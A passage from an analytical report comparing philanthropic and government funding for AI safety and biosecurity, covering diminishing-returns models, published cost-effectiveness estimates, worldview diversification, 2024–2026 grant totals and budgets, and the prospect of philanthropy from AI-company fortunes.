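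In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to causes such as AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* repeats this figure. If this relationship held at every level of spending, η would be about 0.7. The ideal spending ratio is now (w₁/w₂)^(1/η). The table applies this formula to weights of 3 and 1, a budget of $400 million and no other donors.

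| η | Where the value comes from | First cause | Second cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell | $380 million | $20 million |
| 0.7 | Karnofsky's guess | $331 million | $69 million |
| 1 | Logarithmic returns | $300 million | $100 million |
| 2 | Invented, for comparison | $254 million | $146 million |

The second cause receives seven times as much in the last row as in the first, although the weights are the same. Nobody has measured η for AI safety or biosecurity, and it may differ between them. A funder can therefore use these formulas to check whether its budget is consistent with its beliefs, but they can't produce a reliable budget on their own.

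### A cost-effectiveness model for biosecurity

In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to calculate the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity spending. They needed a probability of human extinction from biological threats, which they estimated in three ways because no historical record could provide it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's first method used the medians from the 2008 Oxford survey, 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. Their second method started from a risk assessment of research that gives pathogens new abilities, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled these figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied them by four to cover the rest of the world. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat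 arbitrary".

The third way was to extrapolate from the death tolls of terrorist attacks and wars. For wars, they used a power law with an exponent of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, and guessed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars on that scale and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction.

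Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their cost estimate on World Bank figures. The Bank had estimated that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring all countries' human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the programme to a century, at a cost of about $250 billion. They assumed that it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because an attacker who could threaten everyone would probably design a weapon to defeat medical defences.

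The cost of saving one year of life is then

C / (N × L × R),

where C is the cost, N the expected number of extinctions in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. For L they used 10^16 life-years, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in the 1.6 million years that humanity might otherwise last. With the survey's 2%, the cost per life-year is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01), or about 13 cents.

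| How they estimated the risk | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

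A discount rate reduces the value of a benefit for each year of delay, so at 5% benefits in the distant future count for almost nothing. Rich countries often consider a health measure reasonable if it costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life. Every estimate in the table easily meets that threshold without discounting, but only the survey-based estimates meet it with discounting. The survey is the least reliable of the three methods because its participants were guessing.

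The undiscounted estimates vary by a factor of nearly 13,000, and that range reflects only uncertainty about the risk. The 1% reduction is also a guess, and if the true figure were 0.1%, every cost would be ten times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended more research before anyone spent large sums. Snyder-Beattie has since become head of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work.

The comparison between the two fields depends on how much risk $250 billion would remove in each, and AI has no estimate like the World Bank's to start from. The Oxford survey's median estimate for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. With the same cost and the same 1% reduction, a life-year would cost 5 cents, but this figure would only reflect the respondents' opinion that AI is more dangerous.

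### A model that includes AI

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) built a single model of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They wanted to show that governments should spend much more on all three even if future generations do not matter. They used ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution.

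1. They combined Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in the next 100 years, or about 1.85% in a decade. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. They projected that a ten-year programme to reduce these risks would cost less than $400 billion. It would include protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety and governance.
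3. They judged that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. Since at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die in a catastrophe, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
5. They valued each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. A discount rate of 7% over ten years reduced this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

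About $510 billion of that benefit would go to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, Shulman and Thornley put the benefits at more than 20 times the cost.

They chose cautious values for the later steps, but the cost and the risk reduction are largely guesses. They supported the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one, and claimed that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains the number clearly but is not evidence for it. With their other cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would fail the test if its effect were half as large as they assumed. The reduction also cannot exceed the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a century instead of 17%, a reduction of 0.1 points would mean removing practically all the risk for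 the decade.

| Input | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological | AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war |
| Probability | Survey, risk assessment and power laws | Ord's judgement |
| Cost | $250 billion for a century, based partly on the World Bank's figures | Under $400 billion for a decade, their own projection |
| Effect | 1% of the extinction risk, a guess | 0.1 percentage points, about 5% of the decade's risk, a guess |
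| Value | 10^16 life-years | $7 million for each American life |

Shulman and Thornley did not separate the effect of spending on AI from that of the other measures, so their result can't show whether a dollar does more good when spent on AI or on biosecurity. At their cautious values, a $10 billion AI programme would break even if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. On Ord's estimate for AI, that is only about 0.15% of the AI risk in a decade. On Fodor's estimate of 1 in 200,000 per century, however, removing all the AI risk for a decade would be worth about $320 million, far less than the programme's cost.

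Spending to reduce AI risk therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test under a wide range of beliefs about that risk, but not under those of the firmest sceptics. The case for pandemic defences depends less on such beliefs, because pandemics are known to happen.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters would not accept a longtermist policy. Such a policy treats the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, so a government following it should be willing to impose great hardship on present citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would pay for the most effective measures anyway, and so would achieve nearly as much. It would also give nuclear war a higher priority than a longtermist policy would.

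### The value of future generations

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest cost estimates depend on counting 1.6 million years of human life that the programme might save. Thorstad, who criticised Ord's account of engineered pandemics, has also argued that such calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. One of his objections is that they ignore the risks of later centuries. Preventing extinction this century is less valuable if something else is likely to cause it soon afterwards.

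Suppose that every century has the same chance r of ending humanity, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later risks, the value rises to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r, an increase of f × v. Removing 1% of this century's risk is therefore worth 1% of the value of one century, whether r is large or small. A higher r means there is more risk to remove now but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

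If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 applied in every century, an extinction now would remove the equivalent of six centuries of human life, or about 6 × 10^12 life-years for 10 billion people. That is about 1,700 times less than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Their survey-based cost per life-year would rise from $0.13–$5 to about $210–$8,300. This is still good value by the standards of health spending in rich countries, but Karnofsky cites an estimate of about $100 per life-year for GiveWell's top malaria charity in 2016. On these assumptions, a donor who wanted to save the most years of life would have chosen the malaria charity.

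The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, and if it survives, better institutions or settlements beyond Earth could make later centuries much safer. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak. But even a 10% chance that the risk falls almost to zero would restore about a tenth of the original 10^16 life-years, making the cost per life-year only ten times higher than in the original model. To reject the large number altogether, a reader has to be very confident that humanity will never become safe. But the whole result would then depend on a small probability of a very large benefit, and nobody has a good way to estimate that probability.

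Thorstad also objects that these models assume a very large population for a very long time, although birth rates are falling in most of the world. Others reject the calculation because they think people who never exist lose nothing.

### If future generations count for little

If AI and an engineered pandemic could both cause extinction, placing less value on the future reduces the value of work on both by the same factor. The balance between them changes only if the case for one depends more on extinction. The estimates from the tournament's superforecasters imply that the case for AI does. They gave AI and all pathogens similar chances of causing a catastrophe (2.13% and 1.8%), but gave AI a much higher chance of causing extinction (0.38%, compared with about 0.012% for all pathogens).

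If returns are logarithmic, AI and biosecurity are equally tractable, and there is no other spending, a funder with $400 million who used the catastrophe figures as weights would give about $217 million to AI and $183 million to biosecurity. A funder who used the extinction figures would give $388 million to AI and $12 million to biosecurity. With the medians from the tournament's specialists, AI would receive about $300 million whether the funder used the catastrophe or the extinction figures.

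The stronger reason that biosecurity keeps its value is that some of its measures also help in ordinary pandemics, a benefit that Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out of their table. If the World Bank's programme had a 20% chance of preventing one pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 in a century, it would save 4.4 million lives on average. Many victims of COVID-19 were old, so ten more years of life each is a more reasonable assumption than the 50 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for attacks. The $250 billion would then buy a year of life for about $5,700, without counting any benefit from preventing extinction. That is more expensive than malaria nets but far below the $100,000 standard.

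In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought that work on long-run risks would be easier to sustain if it also had benefits that people could verify soon, but it warned that the people doing it might lose sight of its long-run purpose. Better hospitals, for example, help in most outbreaks but might do little in the worst ones.

Some AI work also has early benefits. Better security protects companies from present-day attacks, and research on reliability improves products. Research on controlling systems much more capable than today's has fewer such benefits, and it loses most of its value if those systems never arrive or prove easy to control. Some biosecurity work has few early benefits. Preventing mirror bacteria would not cure any existing disease, and a refuge for a few thousand survivors would be almost useless in an ordinary pandemic. A funder who gives little weight to future generations should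 therefore compare individual projects, because "AI" and "biosecurity" are too broad to rank by early benefits.

### Dividing a budget among worldviews

Coefficient Giving responds to such disagreements with worldview diversification, which means dividing its money among several sets of moral and factual assumptions that it finds plausible. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals.

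The case against this policy is that if one worldview points to much better opportunities than the others, money spent on the others is largely wasted. Philanthropists also have less reason to diversify than investors do, because they can't go bankrupt by failing to do good.

Karnofsky replied with a calculation involving ten worldviews. With a tenth of the budget each, nine of them would produce 1 unit of good apiece and the best would produce 5. If giving ten times as much does only twice as much good, spending everything on the best one produces 10 units, while dividing the money equally produces 5 + 9, or 14. Dividing equally does better only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. If the best were 100 times as good as the others, spending everything on it would produce 200 units, and dividing the money equally would produce only 109.

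He also imagined people with different values who had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever had the money should support everyone's most important causes until returns fell sharply. Coefficient Giving now bases its case mainly on moral philosophy. It argues that there may be no common scale for comparing, for instance, animal suffering with the survival of civilisation, although it concedes that this is controversial.

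In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its available money for longtermist work and about 10% for straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Each share would have its own standard for judging grants. The funders behind Good Ventures would make the final decision.

This policy protects both biosecurity and AI from competition with malaria nets and farm animal welfare, but it does little to help a funder choose between them. Both belong mainly to the global catastrophic risk worldview, so they compete for the same share of the money, and the funder still has to compare their marginal returns.

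Separate shares can also lead to waste. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, pointed out that another allocation might be better by every worldview's standards. This problem is likely to affect biosecurity. In an invented example, a health fund and a catastrophe fund each have $10 million. The health fund can buy 100 units of health, and the catastrophe fund can buy 100 units of long-run safety. Two vaccine projects each cost $10 million and yield 60 units of health and 60 of safety. Each fund rejects them because 60 is less than 100. If the funds paid for both projects together, they would get 120 units of health and 120 of safety instead of 100 of each.

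Sempere acknowledges that trade between worldviews could probably fix the flaw, but thinks this would leave a deeper problem unsolved. Open Philanthropy had already considered treating worldviews as agents that could make deals with each other. Finding good deals would require estimates of how each project performs by each worldview's standards, the comparisons that diversification was meant to avoid.

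### The limits of marginal thinking

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Berger, by then its chief executive, wrote that the organisation had historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. It still faces some decisions in which more money for one fund means less for another. But it directed over $1 billion in 2025, nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026, and Berger wants his colleagues to focus more on ambitious goals and less on marginal trade-offs.

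His main reason is that many of the best grants were far better than the weakest one the organisation was willing to make. Often there was nothing to fund until its staff recruited a founder or helped start a new group. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

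The formula with fixed weights leaves this out because it treats the available projects as given, whereas a funder can create new ones and so raise the weight of a cause. A field may look like a poor use of the next dollar only because it lacks people to run good projects. But successes are easy to remember, and Berger does not say in his letter how many small early grants led to nothing. Starting organisations also uses a lot of staff time, which may be scarcer than money. Berger would rather build organisations that could use much more money in later years, so he warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026.

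He wants some staff to act as "general managers" who take responsibility for a whole problem. One of his examples is Snyder-Beattie, whose plan against engineered pandemics has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that resist the spread of disease, systems that can detect any pathogen, and rapid development of medical treatments. For AI, Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make things go well, and it spreads its grants across work that seems useful in many possible futures.

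Berger also warns that funders who take this approach may come to believe they have all the answers and treat the groups they support as subcontractors. A marginal funder needs no grand strategy and can support any project that is cost-effective enough, including one its own staff would never have proposed.

His own view of AI has changed since he placed it third in 2014. He writes that he at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that for several years he half expected progress to slow. It did not, and he now treats continued rapid progress as the default.

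## What the grant records show

Grant records show how funders divided their money, including money they allocated without a formal model. The totals below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations to start).

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Ratio |
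|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion in the full year | more than $150 million by September | unclear |

In both complete years, AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity. The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI figure is a projection for twelve months and the biosecurity figure covers about eight. Dividing one by the other gives 6.7. If biosecurity grants continued at the same monthly rate, they would reach about $225 million by December, and the ratio would be about 4.4. But grant totals vary from month to month. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a few large biosecurity grants in the autumn could also change the ratio considerably.

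The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding depends more on which grants are counted than on which year is chosen. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger gave much lower AI totals of $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, because he counted only the Technical AI Safety team's grants. With those totals, the ratios fall to 1.5 and 2.4. The wider totals are the fairer comparison, since the biosecurity figures include policy and training as well as research. Even the wider totals may be too low, because Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy but does not mention it when describing them.

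Grant totals may also leave out investments. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has promised the foundation future equity from its holdings in both fields.

Coefficient Giving committed $4.5 billion to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends for 2026 to 2028, including $1 billion for 2026 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). In the funder's 2026 budget, AI safety funding has therefore caught up with funding for these charities, while biosecurity funding remains several times smaller.

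### What the biosecurity money buys

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited proposals of up to 500 words from anyone with a relevant project. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists four main kinds of work:

- **Protective equipment and clean air.** Earlier grants went to ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of respirators for critical workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops ways to disinfect air. One suggested project would test whether common household textiles could replace air filters in an emergency.
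- **Safeguards on technology.** The team wants tests of AI models that are credible enough to make people act on a bad result, and better filters against misuse. It also suggests trials of how much AI helps experts, one of the largest gaps in the research on uplift.
- **Policy.** The team has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with scientists on a response to mirror life. It would also pay for campaigns for government stockpiles and for laws that require DNA suppliers to check their customers.
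- **Training.** Possible projects include university fellowships and a programme that matches co-founders.

The team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026 and had already passed $150 million by September.

Its longer-term plan is the one Berger praised in his letter. In *The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie says he prefers general defences to a list of vaccines for known threats because an attacker could choose something that is not on the list. Mirror bacteria would probably have been missing from most such lists. Any pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, so a good mask should work against all the airborne ones. The plan sets a goal for each of its first three parts.

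| Part | Goal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's critical workers can get a reusable respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for the United States |
| Resistant buildings | Randomly chosen people can adapt a building within two weeks, so that 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer pathogens get in | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Detection | People recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most of humanity | Under about $100 million a year |
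| Medical treatments | Scientists develop them after identifying the threat | No estimate |

Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three parts could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The detection goal is to notice the pathogen when it has infected about 0.1% of people, because if infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, a roughly thousandfold increase.

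The estimate for respirators is more doubtful. The plan would buy 30 million of them for under $500 million, or less than $17 each, but the same post gives a typical price of $20 to $80. At $50 each, the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie expects that a determined effort would bring the price down, and some overseas manufacturers already claim to make respirators for under $5. The $500 million also covers only the United States. At the same cost per head, covering the whole world would cost about $12 billion, so most of the money would have to come from governments.

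The masks would also have to work as well in practice as in theory. Such a respirator typically removes 99% of incoming particles. If everyone's mask also filtered the air they breathed out, transmission between two wearers would fall by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100), but only while both wore their masks. If a disease had a reproduction number of 5 and 30% of infections happened during meals or sleep, those infections alone would keep the number at about 1.5, and the outbreak would grow. The plan therefore also depends on most people staying at home and on workers having safe places to take their masks off. Mirror bacteria in soil and dust would make such places much harder to provide, which is the reason for the work on buildings.

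In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving placed adaptable medical treatments and detection by genetic sequencing outside its core priorities, although they belong to two of the plan's four parts. It had funded some detection before. Kaufman's *Scaling Our Pilot Early-Warning System* describes a $3 million grant to expand a pilot that looks for new pathogens by sequencing. Governments already spend heavily on medical treatments, which may explain part of the choice, but the call gives no reason.

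### What the AI money buys

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is larger than the Technical AI Safety team's total for 2025 and more than twice that year's total for biosecurity.

Resolution wants to find alignment methods that justify more confidence than present ones, by combining mathematical theory with experiments and using AI systems to speed up both. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as a base grant and says the other $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing it needs. The money will pay for AI models for reasoning assistance, chips for small and medium-sized experiments, and salaries well above the norm for universities and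 charities. Resolution's founders would also consider evidence that alignment is hard a useful result. That is reasonable for research, but it makes the grant's effect on risk difficult to predict, because such evidence would reduce the danger only if companies or governments acted on it.

Redwood Research, another technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It is known for research on AI control, methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

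Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four. It will roughly triple its capacity and add research on the economics of AI. This work should help others judge how quickly to act, much as disease surveillance helps a health service, though it doesn't directly make AI systems safer.

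These three grants come to about $300 million, nearly a third of the projected AI total for 2026. Two of them run for several years, so the 2026 total reflects commitments more than that year's research. Redwood's grant averages about $35 million a year and Epoch AI's about $23 million.

Coefficient Giving now also decides much faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Resolution received confirmation six weeks after its first conversation with the funder. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman waited 12 days for approval of an initial $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions are valuable if transformative AI may arrive within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks possible, but they leave less time to find flaws in a proposal.

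### Other private funders

Several other philanthropic funders support both fields, and they also give most of their money to AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. The running total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Longview also works on biosecurity but does not seem to publish a comparable total for it.

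The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Most of its grants fund work to reduce existential risk from AI.

The clearest shift towards AI is at EA Funds, which collects donations from effective altruists. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of about $43,000 each. In 2026, EA Funds announced that this fund was closing and that a new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of its role, starting with about $1 million. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds says this is because it sees fewer opportunities in the rest of biosecurity and has little expertise there, though its lack of expertise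 is not evidence about the size of the risk.

These funders' judgements are not fully independent. A group including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund committed more than $30 million to the research organisation FAR.AI in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Some funders also pass money through one another, so adding their totals would count some dollars twice.

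AI companies fund outside research too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, an international research fund. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team ran the project, and several team members then helped found Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic shareholders may soon give much larger sums.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of biosecurity, started its programme in 2000, before the anthrax letters and before any of these organisations existed, and closed it about a decade later. Berger found that the field had little private money by 2014. Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity in 2015. A field with only one or two large donors can therefore lose most of its private money when one of them changes its priorities, even if the danger has not changed.

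### Government spending

Governments divide their money very differently. The US health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, spends about $3 billion a year on the five programmes in this table. The figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* and are in millions of dollars.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of vaccines, drugs and tests (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
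| Purchase of new medical products (Project BioShield) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Total | 3,138 | 3,218 | 2,953 |

Part of the apparent $265 million cut in the 2027 request is a transfer. The request would also create a management office with a budget of $290 million, which would take over the stockpile's staff costs, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request Highlights*. Congress may not accept the request. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Bill* would instead add $105 million for developing and buying medical products against such threats.

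Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal office for testing advanced AI, up to $10 million for 2026. That is less than a third of what Redwood Research will receive from one donor in an average year. The money comes out of $55 million for AI research at the centre's parent agency, NIST, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027.

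A House committee has approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 for a federal AI security centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In biodefence, by contrast, officials can price a stockpile by counting doses.

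Britain spends relatively more on AI safety. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) set out an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The £165 million includes £100 million for the new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical treatments.

The lab's headline figure of up to £300 million is a misleading measure of spending. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the two companies' share of up to £200 million will be computing, credits for their models, access and technical support. The government has not said how many years its own £100 million will cover. A year earlier, it announced a much larger sum for conventional biosecurity. *Greater security delivered for the British people with record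 billion-pound investment* (2025) describes a national centre at Weybridge that will renew the country's ageing high-containment laboratories for animal diseases.

Some important tasks are short of money despite the size of government biodefence budgets. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that the international unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and $2.2 million a year. A foundation could double that budget with a grant that is small by the standards of either biotechnology or AI risk funding.

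### What the split implies

If returns to spending were logarithmic and no one else funded either field, Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants would imply that it gives AI about 5.4 times as much weight as biosecurity.

The split does not show how large the organisation thinks each risk is, because it also depends on tractability. A funder who accepted Ord's ratio of 3 could justify the split by believing that doubling AI spending removes 1.8 times as large a share of AI risk as doubling biosecurity spending removes of biological risk. One who accepted the superforecasters' ratio of 38 for extinction could justify it by believing that biosecurity is seven times as tractable as AI safety.

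The inference is even weaker when other funders' spending is counted. The next table shows Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants plus different shares of the $3.1 billion that the US preparedness programmes received in 2025.

| Share of US spending that counts | Biosecurity total | Implied weight of AI relative to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 1% | $96 million | 3.6 |
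| 10% | $379 million | 0.9 |
| All | $3.2 billion | 0.1 |

If a tenth of the government's money serves the same purpose as foundation money, the grants imply roughly equal weights for the two causes. Either 1% or 10% is defensible, since much of the budget pays for products against anthrax, smallpox and influenza that would be of little use against an unfamiliar pathogen. Counting safety spending by other AI funders and AI companies would shift the result the other way. An additional $351 million would double every figure in the last column.

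Staff shortages are another reason not to treat the split as a considered judgement about the two risks. The logarithmic rule assumes that a funder can move money freely between causes, but Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. About 70 of its staff worked on AI safety in mid-2026, while its biosecurity page lists 11, a ratio of about six to one. The money may follow the number of people available to investigate grants. Managers choose how many people to hire, but a new team takes years to build, so current staffing partly reflects past decisions and who happened to apply.

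Both fields also lack people to start and run projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for founders of AI safety initiatives. Scharfman and Strahle, who write for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, similarly think biosecurity has useful measures but lacks the teams to deploy them. A field with fewer founders will receive less money this year, even if a funder thinks it is more important.

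The ratio of AI to biosecurity grants depends partly on how grants relevant to both fields are classified, even though the classification doesn't change the work they fund. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team worries that AI could help attackers and that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways, so some of its grants are for safeguards on AI models. If a fifth of the 2025 biosecurity grants had gone to such work, counting them as AI grants would have raised the ratio from 5.4 to 7.0. If a tenth of the AI grants had mainly reduced biological risk, counting them as biosecurity grants would have lowered it to about 3.2.

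It is tempting to explain the gap by the cost of computing and of competing with AI companies for staff, some of whom could earn millions of dollars a year there. Under the logarithmic rule, however, higher prices do not change the ideal split. If everything in AI safety costs p times as much, S dollars buy only S/p as much work, and

w × ln(S/p) = w × ln(S) − w × ln(p).

The last term does not depend on S, so the next dollar does as much good as before. High prices would justify a larger AI budget only if returns diminished faster than this. If η were 2, for instance, doubling prices would raise the ideal ratio of AI to biosecurity spending by about 41%.

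The cost of computing probably matters mainly because grantmakers are scarce. A funder can give a good laboratory tens of millions of dollars for chips after one investigation, whereas dividing the same sum among a dozen small biosecurity projects might take a dozen investigations. A funder short of staff will therefore commit more money per hour of work to AI, even if it values the two fields equally. Large purchases of respirators would also let biosecurity grantmakers commit more money per hour, and they may explain some of the recent growth in Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, but Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown that would show whether they do.

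### Evidence on results

Berger's March 2026 letter briefly lists Coefficient Giving's biggest successes since it began, none of them in biosecurity. Berger credits global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives and animal welfare grants with improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. For AI, the letter lists helping to build a field of research, beginning seven years before ChatGPT.

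That omission is weak evidence about biosecurity, because a programme to prevent rare disasters may have no visible results to report even if it is working. The best candidate for a biosecurity success is probably the restraint on mirror life, which followed research that Coefficient Giving had funded. But scientists might have raised the alarm without the grants, so it is uncertain how much the grants contributed.

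Most of the evidence on AI safety concerns people and research. The high share of MATS graduates who work in the field shows that the programme trains or selects people whom employers want. It does not show how many would have found similar jobs without the programme, or how much safer their work has made any AI system. The value of Redwood Research's methods is similarly hard to judge, because it depends on whether companies use them and whether they still work on more capable models.

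The four-part defence plan is easier to check, because an auditor could count respirators or time a group of volunteers as they adapt a building. Those checks would not measure how much the risk had fallen. In an introduction to an interview with Snyder-Beattie, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reported that his team thinks its plan could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half.

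It is also a very bold one. Halving Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would remove about 1.7 percentage points of risk over a century, or roughly 0.17 points in a decade. Even if the plan cost $12 billion worldwide, it would be more than 50 times as cost-effective as the programme in Shulman and Thornley's model, which spends up to $400 billion to remove 0.1 points. They deliberately chose a cautious figure, which explains some of the gap. The rest suggests either that the plan is extraordinarily cost-effective or that its supporters expect too much of it.

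Neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution gave a similar estimate when announcing the large AI grants, so even this optimistic number cannot be compared with one for AI. Independent forecasters could make both estimates. They have already estimated how far safeguards on AI models and DNA orders would reduce the chance of a human-caused epidemic. A funder could ask them how far a stockpile of respirators would reduce deaths in a catastrophic pandemic, and how far success at Resolution would reduce the chance of losing control of AI. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would come from people who had not designed either programme.

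## AI fortunes as a source of the money

Coefficient Giving has drawn most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Tuna and Moskovitz. Over the next few years, a much larger sum may come from people and institutions that own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of it would pay for research into the dangers of those companies' products.

### How large the sum could be

Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made the most widely quoted estimate. Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's seven co-founders and Anthropic's employees, and got about $370 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owned 26% of OpenAI, accounted for about $220 billion of this. She then assumed that donors would give away a tenth of their assets each year:

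$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year.

Berger rounds the assets up to $400 billion, which works out to about $40 billion a year in donations. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he says this would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving.

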